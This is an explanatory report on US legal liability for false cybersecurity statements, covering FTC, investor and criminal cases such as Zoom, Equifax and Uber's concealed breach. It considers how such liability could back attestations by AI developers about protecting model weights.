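# Legal liability for misrepresenting cybersecurity, and what it could do for security attestations by AI developers

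## What makes a statement about security unlawful

In the United States, a company that overstates its cybersecurity to customers, investors or a government agency can face a lawsuit or a fine, and people who lie to federal investigators about a break-in can go to prison. No single statute covers these false statements, so regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs use older laws on consumer deception, securities fraud, false claims for public money and obstruction of justice. Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to add rules specifically for AI developers.

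The asset most at stake for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, is the model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Suppose a reviewer must judge, before a large training run starts, whether a developer could protect the new weights from theft. The developer might supply an attestation (a signed statement that certain facts are true) about its security posture, meaning its protections and how well they work. The reviewer could test some of these claims but would have to take the developer's word for much of the rest, so it matters what the developer stands to lose if the attestation is false.

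Outsiders see little of these protections. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes them as below the third level. Anthropic objected that the reviewers, from the research organisation RAND, had worked without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the rating, but nearly everyone else outside the company lacks that access too.

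The companies' own publications fill only part of the gap. Anthropic's first risk report under version 3 of its safety policy gave weight security about two pages. The next report, in August 2026, listed ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer has good reason not to publish its weak points, but readers must then take some of its account on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

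### Model weights and the RAND security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they embody the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the expense of development, but to use a stolen copy still needs the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer's usage limits and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

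The developer also cannot get the copy back. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a file of weights keeps working for whoever holds it, and its owner cannot check how many duplicates exist. RAND counted one, and perhaps two, leaks of a leading model's weights: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Damages paid after a theft may compensate somebody but do not undo it, which is the argument for getting an accurate statement before the run.

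RAND's scale grades a system's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. At security level 1 (SL1), that attacker is an amateur; at SL2, a professional making an opportunistic or moderate effort; and at SL3, a cybercrime syndicate or an insider such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on measures that take years to plan, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A developer that discovered an SL5 shortfall just before a training run could not fix it in time.

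RAND's scale of security levels gives developers and reviewers a common vocabulary, but it is an awkward basis for a legal claim. RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and split deeply over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Two honest specialists could therefore disagree about whether a developer "meets SL4". A specific claim, such as that the developer requires two people to approve access to the weights, would be easier to settle.

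An attestation about weights would also leave out other things worth stealing, such as the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which a person can give away in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) presents a parallel five-level scale for these methods and know-how.

### Weak security, false statements and hidden breaches

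Having poor security, lying about it and concealing a break-in are separate matters in law, even when one incident involves all of them.

Poor security is unlawful only if it breaches a duty, which may come from a contract, an industry-specific rule, negligence law or the federal ban on unfair business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. That test fits a retailer that loses its customers' card details better than it fits an AI developer whose model weights are stolen, because the people harmed by a stolen model may never have dealt with the developer.

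A truthful admission of weakness gives a plaintiff little basis for a claim. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report states that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. If such an attacker stole the model weights, nobody could say that this passage had misled them. Someone could say so if the report had claimed that the same protections stop "all known threats."

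Liability for a false statement depends on the gap between what a company says and the facts, so a company with better protections than its rivals can still be liable if it overstates them. Some proceedings do not require a breach. The FTC does not have to prove actual injury to consumers in a deception case (Fair, 2019), and it can ask a court to stop the practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, also centred its failed case against the software company SolarWinds on alleged misstatements.

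Liability for concealment depends on a duty to speak. Breach-notification laws, securities rules and contracts can each create that duty. Anyone who hides evidence from an official investigation also risks a criminal charge. Uber's former security chief was convicted of a felony for covering up a breach while the FTC was investigating the company, not for the weak security that let the hackers in.

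The duty to report the theft of model weights is still narrow. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires them to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death, bodily injury", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A theft by someone who has not yet used the model appears to fall outside that category. A developer may also not notice a theft. RAND observed that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer could sign an honest attestation while an attacker is already inside its network.

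### The elements of a false-statement claim

Most legal claims over false statements share the same core elements, though each statute has its own version and some omit one. In a hypothetical case, a developer's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for its cybersecurity, signs a pre-training attestation: "We encrypt every copy of our model weights, and nobody opens one without a second person's approval." In fact, a research team keeps an unencrypted copy on a server, where any team member can open it without approval.

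There must be a statement of fact. The CISO's sentence qualifies, because an investigator can check it. "Our security is world-class" probably does not, because it is what lawyers call puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on and so not actionable as fraud. Context can matter, since a boast that means little on a billboard may mean more beside a list of specific controls. "We believe we meet SL3" is harder to classify. It is an opinion, but in securities law an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts that undercut it, such as that nobody ever tested the controls. A pre-training attestation raises a further difficulty, because the weights do not yet exist when it is signed. The developer can state facts about its present controls, but it can only promise to protect the finished model. Consumer law covers some broken promises. The FTC's policy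 statement on deception includes failure to perform promised services among its examples.

The statement must be false, or misleading because of what it omits. The CISO's sentence is false because of the copy on the research team's server. If the CISO had known about that copy and written only "we encrypt our weights in storage", the statement might be defensible as a description of the main archive but could still mislead by omitting the copy. If the team made the copy a month after the CISO signed, the sentence was true at signing, and liability would require something more, such as a promise to keep the attestation up to date.

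The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it matters to the decision of the person who receives it. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decisions, wording that the FTC (2016) carried over from its 1983 policy. For false claims on public money, the U.S. Code's section *False claims* requires that the falsehood have a natural tendency to influence payment or be capable of influencing it. A reviewer deciding whether training may begin would surely care about an unencrypted copy, but probably not about a wrong version number for the encryption software. Materiality can also depend on the audience, since someone who pays for a chatbot to plan meals may not care where the weights are.

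Fraud also requires scienter, which means knowing that the statement is false or, under many statutes, being reckless about whether it is true. A CISO who knew about the server has scienter, and one who signed after ignoring two warnings from engineers may well have it. One who ordered a careful inventory that missed the server does not. Scienter is harder to show in large organisations, because the engineer who knows the truth and the executive who signs are often different people, and courts disagree about how far a plaintiff may combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company. The FTC avoids this problem in deception cases because it does not have to show intent.

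Finally, the statement has to reach an audience that the law in question protects, such as consumers, investors, or officials paying out public money. The same sentence may be actionable on a company's website but not in a letter to a non-profit reviewer. The non-profit might still sue under state fraud or contract law, but it would usually have to show that it relied on the letter and lost something as a result. A reviewer concerned with public safety may have no loss that a court can measure in money.

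### The main legal routes

The table sets out the routes as they usually run. State consumer laws in particular vary a good deal.

| Route | Who can sue | Whom the statement must reach | State of mind | Usual sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection | FTC; state attorneys general; consumers under many state laws | Consumers | None for FTC deception; varies by state | Order to stop and to run a security programme; sometimes money |
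| Securities fraud | SEC; investors who traded; federal prosecutors | Investors, in connection with a securities trade | Knowledge or recklessness; negligence for some SEC charges; wilfulness for crimes | Damages, civil penalties, bars on serving as an officer; prison in criminal cases |
| False Claims Act | Justice Department; whistleblowers in the government's name | Government, or a recipient of its money, in support of a claim | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Triple damages plus a penalty for each claim |
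| Criminal obstruction and false statement | Federal prosecutors only | Federal officials; for obstruction, usually a pending proceeding | Knowing and wilful falsehood; corrupt intent for obstruction | Fine; commonly up to five years in prison |
| AI-specific statutes (California's SB 53) | State attorney general | No set audience; the subject must be catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework | No proof of intent, but an exemption for reasonable good-faith statements | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |

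SB 53 comes closest to the subject of a weight-security attestation. It requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk and also covers cybersecurity. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments before passage exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is small compared with the training costs RAND cited for 2023 models.

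Liability under the False Claims Act can be much larger, but the Act applies only where there is a request for government money or property, or an obligation to pay the government. An attestation that a developer gives purely to obtain permission to train would ordinarily involve neither. Where the Act applies, the U.S. Code requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. A court may reduce triple damages to double if a company reports what it knows within 30 days of learning it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any government action has begun.

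The Act also lets a private person bring a suit, called a qui tam suit, and take a share of the recovery. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal and gives the evidence to the government, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the suit. In the invented case, the whistleblower could be an engineer on the research team who knows about the unencrypted copy when the reviewer, and perhaps the CISO, does not.

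## Public promises about security: consumer regulators and investors, from 2002

The False Claims Act applies only when public money is involved, but companies make most of their statements about security to customers and shareholders. In the United States, the FTC and investors have often challenged these statements. The FTC, which acts for consumers, can seldom collect money for a first violation. Investors who lost money on a company's shares can recover hundreds of millions of dollars, but unlike the FTC, they usually have to prove scienter. Nearly all of these disputes ended before trial, so no court has tested most of the alleged facts.

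### Four FTC cases

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC began applying that ban to promises about data security in the early 2000s, and Microsoft was one of its first targets.

Microsoft's Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one username and password, and an add-on called Passport Wallet stored their card numbers. Microsoft advertised that Passport "achieves a high level of Web Security". The FTC, in its complaint *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), read that phrase as an implied promise of reasonable protection. It alleged that Microsoft had no adequate procedures for preventing or detecting unauthorised access, finding vulnerabilities, or keeping the records that a security audit would need. The FTC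 also challenged a narrower claim that was easier to check, that purchases through Wallet were safer, alleging that most customers got identical security without it.

The FTC began investigating Passport after consumer groups complained, though nobody had shown that hackers had broken into it. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said of such cases, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

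Microsoft settled with the FTC without admitting a violation and paid no fine. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002), the order barred the company from misrepresenting its security and required a written security programme with a named person accountable for it. Within a year, and every two years after that, an independent professional had to certify that the programme met the order's requirements and worked. The order was to last 20 years. Many later FTC settlements follow the same pattern.

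Wyndham, a hotel company, made more specific promises. Its privacy policy referred to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to safeguards such as "128-bit encryption" and "fire walls", according to *Third Circuit to Wyndham (Part II)* on the legal-analysis site Mondaq. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham had failed to use encryption, firewalls and other ordinary protections.

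Wyndham, unlike Microsoft, fought the case. It lost its motion to dismiss the deception and unfairness claims, and then appealed. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled in August 2015 that the FTC's power over unfair practices extends to cybersecurity. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had deceived its guests, because the deception claim was not before it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) noted. Lawyers often cite the ruling as the foundation of the FTC's authority over cybersecurity. The judges still thought the privacy policy relevant to fairness. They wrote that a company "does not act equitably" when it attracts customers with a privacy policy and then fails to honour it, a passage quoted in Hunton's *Third Circuit Decides the FTC Will Be the Primary Authority*. Wyndham settled in December 2015. It paid nothing, but accepted a 20-year order to run a security programme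 for card data, with annual outside audits.

The case against the videoconferencing company Zoom shows how much easier it is to test a technical claim. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, meaning that only the people in a conversation hold the keys to decode it. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*, the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys on its own servers, including some in China, and could have used those keys to access the content of customers' meetings. Zoom had also advertised 256-bit encryption but used 128-bit keys, which offer less protection. It promised encrypted cloud storage for recordings but left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

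Zoom had also told customers that it "takes security seriously". The FTC mentioned that phrase as background, but its three counts about security promises were based on Zoom's claims about end-to-end encryption, key length and stored recordings. The FTC could easily argue that encryption mattered to customers, because Zoom had named it in a blog post as one of the reasons for its growth. The November 2020 settlement required Zoom to stop misrepresenting its security, run a security programme, submit to an independent assessment every two years and report breaches to the FTC. The commissioners approved it 3–2. According to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlement with Zoom*, the dissenters objected that the settlement gave users no redress and imposed no penalty on Zoom.

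GoDaddy, one of the world's largest website hosts, used vaguer language. It advertised "award-winning security" and said its team worked around the clock to "meticulously monitor" threats. In its complaint, *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc*, the FTC alleged that before 2020 the company reviewed the logs of one of its main hosting services only occasionally and by hand. In September 2020 its main inventory tool covered about 15,000 of some 450,000 devices. Staff could log in with administrator rights without a second proof of identity. An intruder stayed in the hosting systems for about six months without setting off an alarm, and the company learned of later intrusions when customers contacted it.

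The claim about monitoring was specific enough to check against those facts, but "award-winning security" was not, and GoDaddy could have called it puffery. The FTC grouped the statements together and alleged that they implied reasonable protection, much as it had with Microsoft. GoDaddy settled, so no judge ruled on whether the statements implied that.

Another count against GoDaddy involved something closer to an attestation. GoDaddy had certified to the US Department of Commerce, and told its customers, that it followed the Privacy Shield principles, a set of rules for transferring personal data from Europe that required reasonable security. The FTC alleged that this claim was deceptive because GoDaddy's security fell short. Europe's top court had struck down the EU version of Privacy Shield in 2020, but the FTC still brought the count because customers had received the assurance. A company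 can therefore face a consumer protection case over a certification to a government department if it also advertises that certification.

The FTC made the GoDaddy order final on 21 May 2025, according to Parker Poe's *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order With Web Hosting Company* (2025). GoDaddy paid no fine, but the FTC barred it from misrepresenting its security or its compliance with official and industry programmes, and required it to have a security programme with outside reviews.

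### No proof of intent, and usually no fine

The FTC looks at the effect of a claim on the people who receive it. Someone who chooses Zoom for a confidential call faces the same risk whether Zoom lied about encryption or its marketing staff misunderstood the term. Congress gave the agency this power to stop harmful practices, and a false claim left on a company's website can do harm even if the company believes it.

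In April 2020 Zoom apologised for the confusion and wrote that it had "never intended to deceive any of our customers". It explained that its use of "end-to-end" differed from the commonly accepted definition. The FTC reproduced the apology in its complaint as evidence that the claim had been wrong. It did not allege that Zoom had known this when it made the claim, and the deception rule did not require it to. The FTC could perhaps have alleged knowledge, since a Zoom white paper of January 2019 had given the ordinary definition.

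The same rule helps explain the weak sanction. The FTC Act sets general standards rather than listing every forbidden claim, so Congress attached penalties mainly to conduct that a company already had specific notice to avoid. Judge Tjoflat (2018) described two routes to a penalty in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC can write a rule that defines an unlawful practice and seek penalties from companies that knowingly break it. If no such rule exists, the FTC brings a case and obtains an order to stop the practice. A company that then violates the order risks a penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

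The maximum penalty rises with inflation. The FTC gave it as $11,000 per violation when it announced the Microsoft settlement in 2002, and as $51,744 in its GoDaddy announcement of January 2025. LifeLock, an identity-protection company, accepted an FTC order in 2010. In 2015 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations that it had broken that order, partly by falsely advertising that it used the same safeguards as financial institutions.

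An FTC order against one company does little to expose its competitors to fines. Under the FTC Act, the agency can seek penalties from another company that knowingly repeats a practice the FTC has already condemned, but only if the earlier order came from a contested case. Microsoft, Zoom and GoDaddy all signed consent orders, which don't count. In most circumstances, those orders would therefore not expose an AI developer to fines if it advertised end-to-end encryption but held the keys itself.

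### LabMD and AMG Capital

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. A file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer exposed a 1,718-page document with personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC accused the company of unfair security practices, not of deception, and ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The wording closely resembled that of the 2002 Microsoft order, but LabMD, unlike Microsoft, had not consented to its order.

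In June 2018 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had been unfair, then asked how a court could enforce the order. The FTC might complain that the company lacked some measure, and two equally qualified experts might disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. If the judge required the measure anyway and it proved inadequate, the FTC could return to demand another, and the court would end up managing the company's security. The court held that an order with such heavy penalties must specify what a company has to do or avoid.

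The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC began to write more specific orders nationwide. The Zoom settlement, for example, required a programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reviews of software updates for security flaws, and safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. The ruling weakened the FTC's power over false statements much less, because "do not misrepresent how you encrypt customers' data" describes conduct to avoid, whereas "have reasonable security" leaves the judge to choose between experts. An AI developer could raise the same objection to an order that simply told it to reach SL4, because RAND's specialists disagree about what that level requires.

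The second setback limited the FTC's power to recover money. For years the FTC had gone directly to federal court under section 13(b) of its statute, which allows it to seek injunctions, and persuaded judges to order companies to repay consumers as well. This had been its main way of obtaining money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case in which a lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held that a power to seek injunctions against future conduct did not include a power to recover money for past conduct.

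The FTC can still seek redress for consumers under section 19, but in a case like Zoom's it would first have to complete its own proceedings and issue a final order. It would then have to convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. The company's state of mind, which hardly matters when the FTC wants a false claim taken down, therefore matters when the agency seeks money, and Zoom's account of a misunderstood term would have carried more weight in a redress case.

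States have their own consumer laws, and some of the largest payments go to them. The hotel company Marriott settled with the FTC in 2024 over a series of data breaches. The FTC imposed no fine, but Marriott paid $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia.

### Investors' suits

Investors who bought shares before bad news came out usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud in securities trading. Besides falsity, materiality and scienter, they have to show that the falsehood caused their loss. A 1995 statute requires their complaint to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. Investors whose suit survives have therefore not proved anything yet, but companies often settle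 rather than hand over their emails and face a jury.

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for shops and restaurants. Hackers entered its network at the end of 2007 and eventually took data on about 130 million cards. Heartland had told investors that it "place[d] significant emphasis on maintaining a high level of security". A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the investors' suit in December 2009, reasoning that the breach didn't show the statement was false, because a company can care a great deal about security and still fail to keep hackers out.

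Heartland's phrase "high level of security" is almost the same as the one the FTC had challenged in the Passport case. But Microsoft said that Passport "achieves" such security, while Heartland said that it put emphasis on it. The investors, unlike the FTC, also had to plead fraud, and a judge ruled on their case, whereas Microsoft never sought a ruling.

The Marriott case shows the gap between consumer and investor law more directly. In November 2018 Marriott disclosed that intruders had been inside the reservation system of Starwood, a hotel chain it bought in 2016, since 2014. Investors sued, citing Marriott's statement that the protection of customer data "is critical to us". The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in April 2022. It reasoned that the investors' facts about poor security at Starwood did not contradict the statement, because Marriott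 had said that data protection was important without claiming that its protection was good. The court found the company's website privacy statement similarly modest, since Marriott had said only that it would "seek to use" reasonable measures. Two years later the FTC alleged that Marriott and Starwood had deceived consumers by claiming to have reasonable security, and obtained its order.

Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, had gone further, telling investors that it had a "highly sophisticated data information network" with "advanced security, protections and redundancies" and that it applied "strong data security" standards. In 2017 hackers used a flaw that the company had failed to patch and took data on about 147 million people. According to the investors' complaint, Equifax had left sensitive data unencrypted and had used "admin" as both the username and the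 password for one web portal. The complaint also described warnings from a security firm that Equifax had hired months before it disclosed the breach.

In January 2019, a federal judge in Georgia allowed the main claims against Equifax and its former chief executive to proceed, but dismissed the claims against three other executives. Equifax had described its existing security as "strong" and "advanced". Those words are vague, but they were about the quality of a system already in place, and Equifax's business depended on keeping other people's data safe. Elementary failures, such as using "admin" as a password, were hard to reconcile with the description. Equifax later settled for $149 million.

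The suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, depended on a risk warning. In early 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data for about three years. According to the complaint, Google's lawyers warned senior executives that disclosing the flaw would bring immediate attention from regulators, and the executives decided not to disclose it. Alphabet had already cautioned investors in its annual report that privacy and security failures could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said there had been "no material changes" to those risks.

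In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived the part of the suit that concerned the quarterly reports. It reasoned that a warning that something might happen can mislead readers if it has already happened. Google had repaired the flaw before it filed the reports, but the court thought they could still be misleading because the damage to users' trust was yet to come. The court rejected the claims based on Google's broader assurances about privacy as too vague. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million, more than twice the Equifax settlement, even though none of the surviving statements made a technical claim.

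In 2023 the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so other courts may treat risk warnings less strictly.

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Investors sued within two weeks, arguing that the company had misled them by calling its technology "validated, tested and certified" when it did not adequately test updates before sending them to customers. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the complaint in January 2026. He thought two statements about compliance with federal government requirements might have been misleading, but found that the investors had not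 pleaded facts that strongly suggested an intent to defraud.

A specific statement therefore helps investors show that a company was wrong, but they still need evidence of what its executives knew. The Equifax investors could cite warnings from a security firm, and the Alphabet investors could cite a memo from Google's own lawyers. A pre-training attestation that named the tests and internal reports behind each claim would make such knowledge easier to prove in a fraud case, because the signer could hardly deny knowing about those tests and reports.

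### Opinions and silence

Security executives often speak in opinions, because few can prove that a network is safe. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had said in documents for a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

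The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But even a sincere speaker can be liable for including a false fact in an opinion, as in "we believe our weights are safe because we encrypt every copy" when some copies aren't encrypted. Omitting facts about the basis for an opinion can also create liability if the omission misleads investors. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company made some serious inquiry, and may have a claim if the company never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government took the opposite view.

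The statement can leave out some doubts. The Court gave the example of a single junior lawyer who disagreed with the rest of the legal team, and thought that omitting this view would not necessarily mislead. Similarly, a developer could probably state its belief that criminals can't steal its weights even if one engineer disagreed. It would face a much greater risk of liability if outside testers had copied the weights the month before.

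*Omnicare* concerned a part of securities law that covers share offerings and does not require investors to prove that the company intended to mislead them. Appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5, which does require investors to prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness.

Companies have more protection when they say nothing. In *Macquarie* (April 2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not told them about a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for its storage tanks. SEC rules required companies to discuss such known trends. The Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors cannot sue under the main false-statement provision of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even when another rule required disclosure. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what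 it leaves out. In the Court's example, a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and investors can sue over some omissions from share-offering documents. Outside those settings, the decision gives a company a reason to publish less. If a developer publishes the claim that "two people must approve every access to our weights" while its managers know of a way around the rule, investors can challenge that claim, but they have no half-truth to challenge if the developer says nothing about the security of its weights.

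## The conviction of Uber's security chief, 2014 to 2026

Investors can rarely sue a company for saying nothing about its security, but a federal agency can demand answers, and anyone who hides the facts from it may be committing a crime. Joseph Sullivan, who ran security at the ride-hailing company Uber from 2015 to 2017, was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a data breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Microsoft, Zoom and Equifax settled, but Sullivan went to trial, and in October 2022 a jury convicted him of two felonies for hiding from the FTC that Uber's data had been stolen. His last appeal failed in June 2026.

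### The FTC's questions

In May 2014 a hacker found a digital key to Uber's storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing service. Someone at Uber had accidentally left the key in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The key opened an unencrypted file that listed the names of about 50,000 drivers with their licence numbers. Uber discovered the breach that September and, after investigating, told the drivers, the FTC and state attorneys general. In March 2015 the FTC opened an investigation into Uber's security and into allegedly deceptive statements the company had made about it.

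A month later Uber hired Sullivan as its first chief security officer, a role much like a CISO's. He had been a federal prosecutor in Northern California, where he helped found a computer crime unit.

In May 2015 the FTC sent Uber a civil investigative demand, a formal order to supply information. Uber later described the details in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, signed in July 2022. One question covered "any Breach or suspected breach", which the FTC defined as unauthorised access to Uber's systems or to personal information in its files, including the 2014 incident. The question applied from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied with the demand, so it also covered any new break-in during the investigation.

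Sullivan supervised some of Uber's written answers to the FTC and gave its staff a presentation on Uber's security in March 2016. When the FTC demanded sworn testimony from a company officer, Uber chose him. He testified on 4 November 2016 about how Uber stored access keys, used AWS and encrypted data. The FTC's lawyers also asked about an earlier written answer, in which Uber had said it had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, wrote in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that nobody had ever suggested he was less than truthful in that testimony. The prosecution concentrated on what he did after testifying.

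### The second theft and the bug bounty

On 14 November, ten days after he testified, Sullivan received an email from a stranger who claimed to have found a "major vulnerability in uber" and copied its database. His team confirmed the theft within about a day. Two hackers had used stolen login details to enter Uber's private GitHub account, where they found another AWS key in the code. They used it to download unencrypted records on about 57 million users and drivers, including about 600,000 licence numbers.

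The team shut the hackers out within hours, reset passwords and replaced the AWS keys. It also kept a shared log of the response, in which staff noted that Sullivan "was just deposed on this specific topic". Sullivan wrote in the log that the incident might "play very badly based on previous assertions", which a witness took to mean Uber's assertions to the FTC. He told a subordinate, "This can't get out." He also gave instructions to tell people outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (2022).

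Uber had a bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in its systems. Such programmes are common in the industry, and Uber fixed more than 160 flaws through its programme in the first 100 days. Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark came up with a theory under which Uber would treat the hackers as its employees or agents. He advised that if Uber secured the data, made sure nobody had passed it on and obtained a non-disclosure agreement, it could then regard the incident as authorised research, which it would not have to disclose.

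The hackers wanted a six-figure sum, and in December 2016 Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin, although the programme normally paid no more than $10,000. They still refused to give their real names, but Uber identified them the following month and had them sign the agreement again.

In the agreement, the hackers falsely promised that they "did not take or store any data". Uber was negotiating with them because they had. Clark testified that the wording was Sullivan's idea, and that Sullivan told him it would stay after Clark pointed out that it was wrong. The hackers also promised not to tell anyone about the flaws or their dealings with Uber without its written permission. In return, Uber promised not to seek civil or criminal remedies against them.

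### What Uber did not tell the FTC

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the theft for a year. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, recounts that Sullivan also approved new statements to the agency that Uber's private data on AWS was encrypted, although the theft had just shown that some of it was not. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel what had happened, but told other employees that he had.

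Uber then negotiated a preliminary settlement with the FTC. During those talks, Sullivan learned that the agency was relying on false information from Uber but did not alert the FTC or the company's lawyers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (2023).

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Travis Kalanick as chief executive in the autumn of 2017 and asked Sullivan about the incident. Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data and that Uber had paid them only after learning who they were. He also edited a subordinate's draft summary to remove the information that the hackers had taken personal details and a very large amount of data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November 2017.

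The FTC withdrew from the preliminary settlement and added the second theft to its complaint. Under a new agreement in October 2018, Uber had to run a privacy programme for 20 years, with outside assessments every two years. It also had to tell the FTC about any breach of consumers' data that it was legally required to report to another US government body. Uber paid $148 million to the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a record at the time, according to MPR News' *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach* (2020). The states also required a security programme with outside assessments for ten years.

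In the 2022 agreement, federal prosecutors promised not to charge Uber. The company accepted responsibility for its employees' concealment of the breach and agreed to help with the case against Sullivan. Prosecutors credited the new management with disclosing the breach voluntarily, strengthening the company's legal and security teams, and cooperating fully.

### The elements of the two crimes

A grand jury indicted Sullivan in September 2020 for obstructing an agency proceeding and for misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. Prosecutors later added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before trial.

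The obstruction statute, section 1505 of the federal criminal code, requires that a proceeding be pending before a federal department or agency, that the defendant know about it, and that the defendant intentionally try to influence, obstruct or impede it "corruptly". The FTC's open investigation met the first requirement. Sullivan had just testified in that investigation and could hardly deny knowing about it, so the trial was mostly about the third requirement.

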